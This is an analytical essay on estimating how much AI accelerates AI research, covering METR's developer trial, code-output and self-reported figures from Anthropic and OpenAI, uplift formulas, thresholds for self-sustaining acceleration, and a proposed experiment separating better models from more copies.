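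Companies more often report how fast their engineers write code, how much code they produce, or what share of the work AI does. All of these measures can rise a lot while research barely speeds up. If a researcher spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part instant, the full day's work still takes half a day.

### A trial that METR could not repeat

In 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomising which of their tasks they could use AI for. According to a later analysis by METR researcher Kwa (2026), AI slowed the developers down by about 20% on average, but they believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

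Measuring the research speed-up requires random assignment, which supplies the missing comparison with work done without AI. But the trial timed individual software tasks, and finishing tasks sooner doesn't necessarily make AI research advance sooner. It also used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between what developers believed and what happened remains more relevant, because most of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

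According to Kwa, METR could no longer run a new trial because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. Such a trial would probably underestimate the productivity gain, because the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR instead surveyed technical workers, who reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

### What eight times as much code is worth

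Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which one researcher's total output rises. He assumed that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. If code output rises by a factor *M* and coding used to take a share β of the time (this β has nothing to do with the difficulty of finding improvements), then

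uplift = *M*^β = 8^0.5 = 2.8

Nobody knows how well code can replace thinking, but the result, surprisingly, hardly depends on this elasticity. If code replaces thinking poorly, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers move time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for total code to rise eightfold. The time this frees for thinking still gives an uplift of 2.75. If code replaces thinking easily, with an elasticity of 2, researchers spend most of their day coding, so each hour needs to be only about five times as productive, and the uplift is 2.9. The larger productivity gain nearly offsets the poorer substitution because 8 is close to *e*², or 7.4, the value at which a small change in the elasticity makes no difference.

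The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before is harder to defend. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without access to AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had access. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same job, near the middle of that range, real output rose only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams how the tasks in a project depend on one another.

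Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The true figure could be higher or lower. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times as productive, his basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

Research needs computation as well as labour, so an uplift of 2.5 makes it less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa borrows a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research grows as labour to the power 0.55 and computation to the power 0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

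That would fit Anthropic's own judgement. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and concentrated in engineering. Anthropic's staff had reported a median fourfold rise in their own output. Under the rule, a fourfold rise gives a speed-up of only 2.1, so the survey result is closer to the system card's judgement than it seems.

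The exponents are uncertain too. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computation. If the exponent is constant, that implies about 0.22 for computation, which leaves 0.78 for labour. An uplift of 2.5 then doubles the pace of research. Two people could therefore agree on how much more each researcher gets done but disagree about whether AI research has doubled in speed.

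### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of AI's role in their research. The figures are self-reported, and neither company said how much AI had sped up its research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the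 work fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The scale describes who does and directs the work, not how long it takes. If the 26% is a share of working time, Claude does its part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude takes as long as a person would, giving it the lead saves no time. The true speed-up may be larger than 1.35 because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, but the index doesn't measure how much time that saves.

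A modest share of automated work does not show that acceleration is small. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR raised this objection to an earlier Anthropic assessment, writing that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before full automation. METR also thought that the staff survey behind the assessment provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

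OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

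If the 3.1 agent-workdays were equivalent to making OpenAI's research staff 4.1 times as large, the staff would work only about 1.5 times as fast, using Davidson and Houlden's median value for the combined effect of crowding and scarce experiments. Even this estimate assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI's own data is evidence against this assumption, since over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning also remained a minimal part of what agents produced.

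OpenAI also reports that experiments per experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It adds that available computation grew significantly over the same period, so some of the increase would have happened without agents. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind all these measures, because the hardest tasks to automate become the bottleneck. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

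Counting the improvements that agents find on their own has a different weakness because it can overstate how many human researchers the agents replace. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may fill many baskets, but people could have picked those apples quickly, so its harvest overstates how many pickers it replaces. The high apples are still there, and once the low branches are bare, adding more robots of the same height doesn't help.

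### Is the feedback strong enough?

A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 doesn't show whether progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a series of cycles in which each improvement affects the next. It finds that progress can be rapid even when a system isn't amplifying its own improvements, and that this amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

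Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at 15% more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimate 9% for recent models. Both figures are only as reliable as their inputs.

The threshold applies if the returns to research are 1 and a gain in training efficiency raises capability as much as an equal proportional gain in training compute. In data on training compute, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so the effect of capability on research must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per point.

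To estimate that effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold one at the end, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also describes what researchers produce, while the condition is about all research effort, including experiments. If we apply Greenblatt's exponent for labour to the gain, the 9% falls to about 5%. But with the fastest growth in training efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the threshold would also fall, to 7%, and their unadjusted 9% would be enough.

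An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the gain grew from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, each of those points raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published data that would confirm or exclude this. Writing for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They regard the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the model, and a unit of software based on research has to measure that same effect.

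The feedback could also be strong for a while and then fade. AI may be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others, especially parts where a computer can quickly check the result. The possible gains in those parts may be limited. If the code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Or suppose training requires two processes, and AI reduces the compute needed for only one of them. As that compute approaches zero, further improvements barely reduce the total compute, however good the AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary period of strong feedback a "growth spurt". A speed-up measured during a growth spurt would be real, but extrapolating it would overestimate later progress.

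### From a speed-up to an amount of labour

Even if a company measured its research speed-up reliably, a forecaster who wanted to express it in equivalent copies would first have to work out how much extra research labour would have had the same effect. The calculation is the same as for crowded AI researchers. If the pace of research grows as labour to the power *p*, speeding it up by a factor of *u* takes *u*^(1/*p*) times the labour. The table applies this formula to a doubling and two smaller speed-ups, with *p* at the top, median and bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

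| Research speed-up | Labour if *p* is 0.6 | Labour if *p* is 0.3 | Labour if *p* is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 10 times | About 100 times |

At the median *p*, a speed-up of 1.2 corresponds to a staff that has not quite doubled, and a speed-up of 1.7 to one almost six times as large. A usable figure for labour therefore requires a far more precise measurement of the pace than anyone has made, and a value of *p* from some other source.

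These multiples also compare a company that uses AI with one that doesn't, whereas a doubling of software compares a new AI with the previous one. Suppose the speed-up rises from 1.5 to 2 in a year and *p* is 0.3. Total research labour then rises 2.6-fold, from 3.9 to 10 times what the people alone supply. If AI and human labour add together, the AI part rises 3.2-fold, from 2.9 to 9.1. If they don't, because people still do tasks that AI can't, the AI part has no single value.

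Even the 3.2-fold rise wouldn't measure software improvement alone, because the company could also have run more AIs, or its staff could have learned which jobs to give them. Suppose the company doubled the chips it uses to run research agents, and practice made its staff 1.3 times as good at using them. If the effects multiply, better software accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.2.

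Running more agents may have a very large effect at present. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless compute per task grew just as fast, the company was using far more AI labour than before, and its models were also changing. Any speed-up over those months combines the effects of more labour and different models, as does the fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues divide among index points. Their 9% attributes the whole gain to better models, although part of it presumably came from running more agents.

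### An experiment to separate better models from more of them

A company could separate the effect of a new model from the effect of more copies by changing one at a time. In the first part of the experiment, every research team uses the same model, and the company randomly assigns each team 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 copies. All teams have similar staff, the same computation for experiments and the same starting point. Their results show how the pace of research rises with the number of copies. In the second part, every team gets 1,000 copies, and the company randomly assigns each team the old model or the new one.

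Suppose teams with 2,000 copies of the old model progress 1.23 times as fast as those with 1,000, and teams with 4,000 copies 1.52 times as fast. Teams with 1,000 copies of the new model progress 1.4 times as fast. On the curve from the first part, 1.4 corresponds to about 3,100 copies of the old model, so each new copy is worth about three old ones. If the new model takes twice as much compute to run, the same chips can run only half as many copies, so the improvement has multiplied software by about 1.5. If the curve levels off before it reaches 1.4, no number of old copies matches the new model, and the improvement can't be measured in this unit.

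This experiment doesn't need a value of *p* from another source, because the first part measures the effect of extra copies directly. It also doesn't require developers to work without AI for comparison, which they now resist. To keep practice from distorting the result, both models would have to be used at the same time, by people with equal experience of each.

The company would also have to control what happens to spare chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, and the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved the chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A team that received fewer copies could likewise use the idle chips for more experiments, which would make extra copies look less valuable than they are.

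The biggest obstacle is the resources the experiment would take. If the results of equally equipped teams typically differ by about half, a company needs some 100 teams to bring the standard error of one comparison down to about 10%. Even then, the estimate of three old copies would range from roughly two to four. The teams would have to work separately for months, because good judgement about research directions takes time to show, and the company would lose the benefit of sharing discoveries between them.

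Cunningham and colleagues propose parts of such an experiment. They would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and computation, and they suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people, which would amount to varying the number of copies of the model. They also ask for a randomised trial of the productivity gained from extra capability, which would amount to varying the model itself.

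An experiment by METR comes fairly close to a direct measurement, on a single task. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR had six AI models each attempt the same task separately, starting from an already highly optimised record of March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000. It estimated that people had worked about 16 hours for each 1% of improvement, or roughly $2,500, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

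METR varied the model and tracked spending, so the same design could show how much more a company must spend on a weaker model to match a stronger one. That ratio is close to the number of copies of the weaker model needed to match the stronger one. But the task has an immediate score and no human colleagues. The agents also made only small contributions, and when two models both achieve almost nothing, the ratio between them is mostly noise. Starting from a record that is easier to beat would give clearer differences, although they might then reflect only how quickly each model finds the easy improvements.

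For want of better data, Cunningham and colleagues describe the exchange between quality and quantity with one exponent, γ. In their formula, effective AI labour is

*K* × *C*^γ

where *K* is the computation used to run AI researchers and *C* is capability, which rises by a factor of *e* with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An older Epoch AI study of how training compute can replace running compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. One more point on the index is then worth 16% to 35% more computation for running the AIs. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, so it is worth between two and four times as much running compute. This agrees with the one to two doublings that Davidson had cited, but it isn't evidence from research either. It combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

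The same formula gives another way to test whether progress can sustain itself. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the effect of capability on research equals γ multiplied by the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, that share would have to be about half to reach the threshold of 15% per point. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget this way would fall just short. No company has published its share, and it can't be calculated from the 100-fold growth at OpenAI, because OpenAI did not say what the share was when the growth began.

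As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. A company could also ask how much more they would make with the same number of copies of next year's model. The answers would at least address the right comparison, but they would be people's estimates of their own productivity, and the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.
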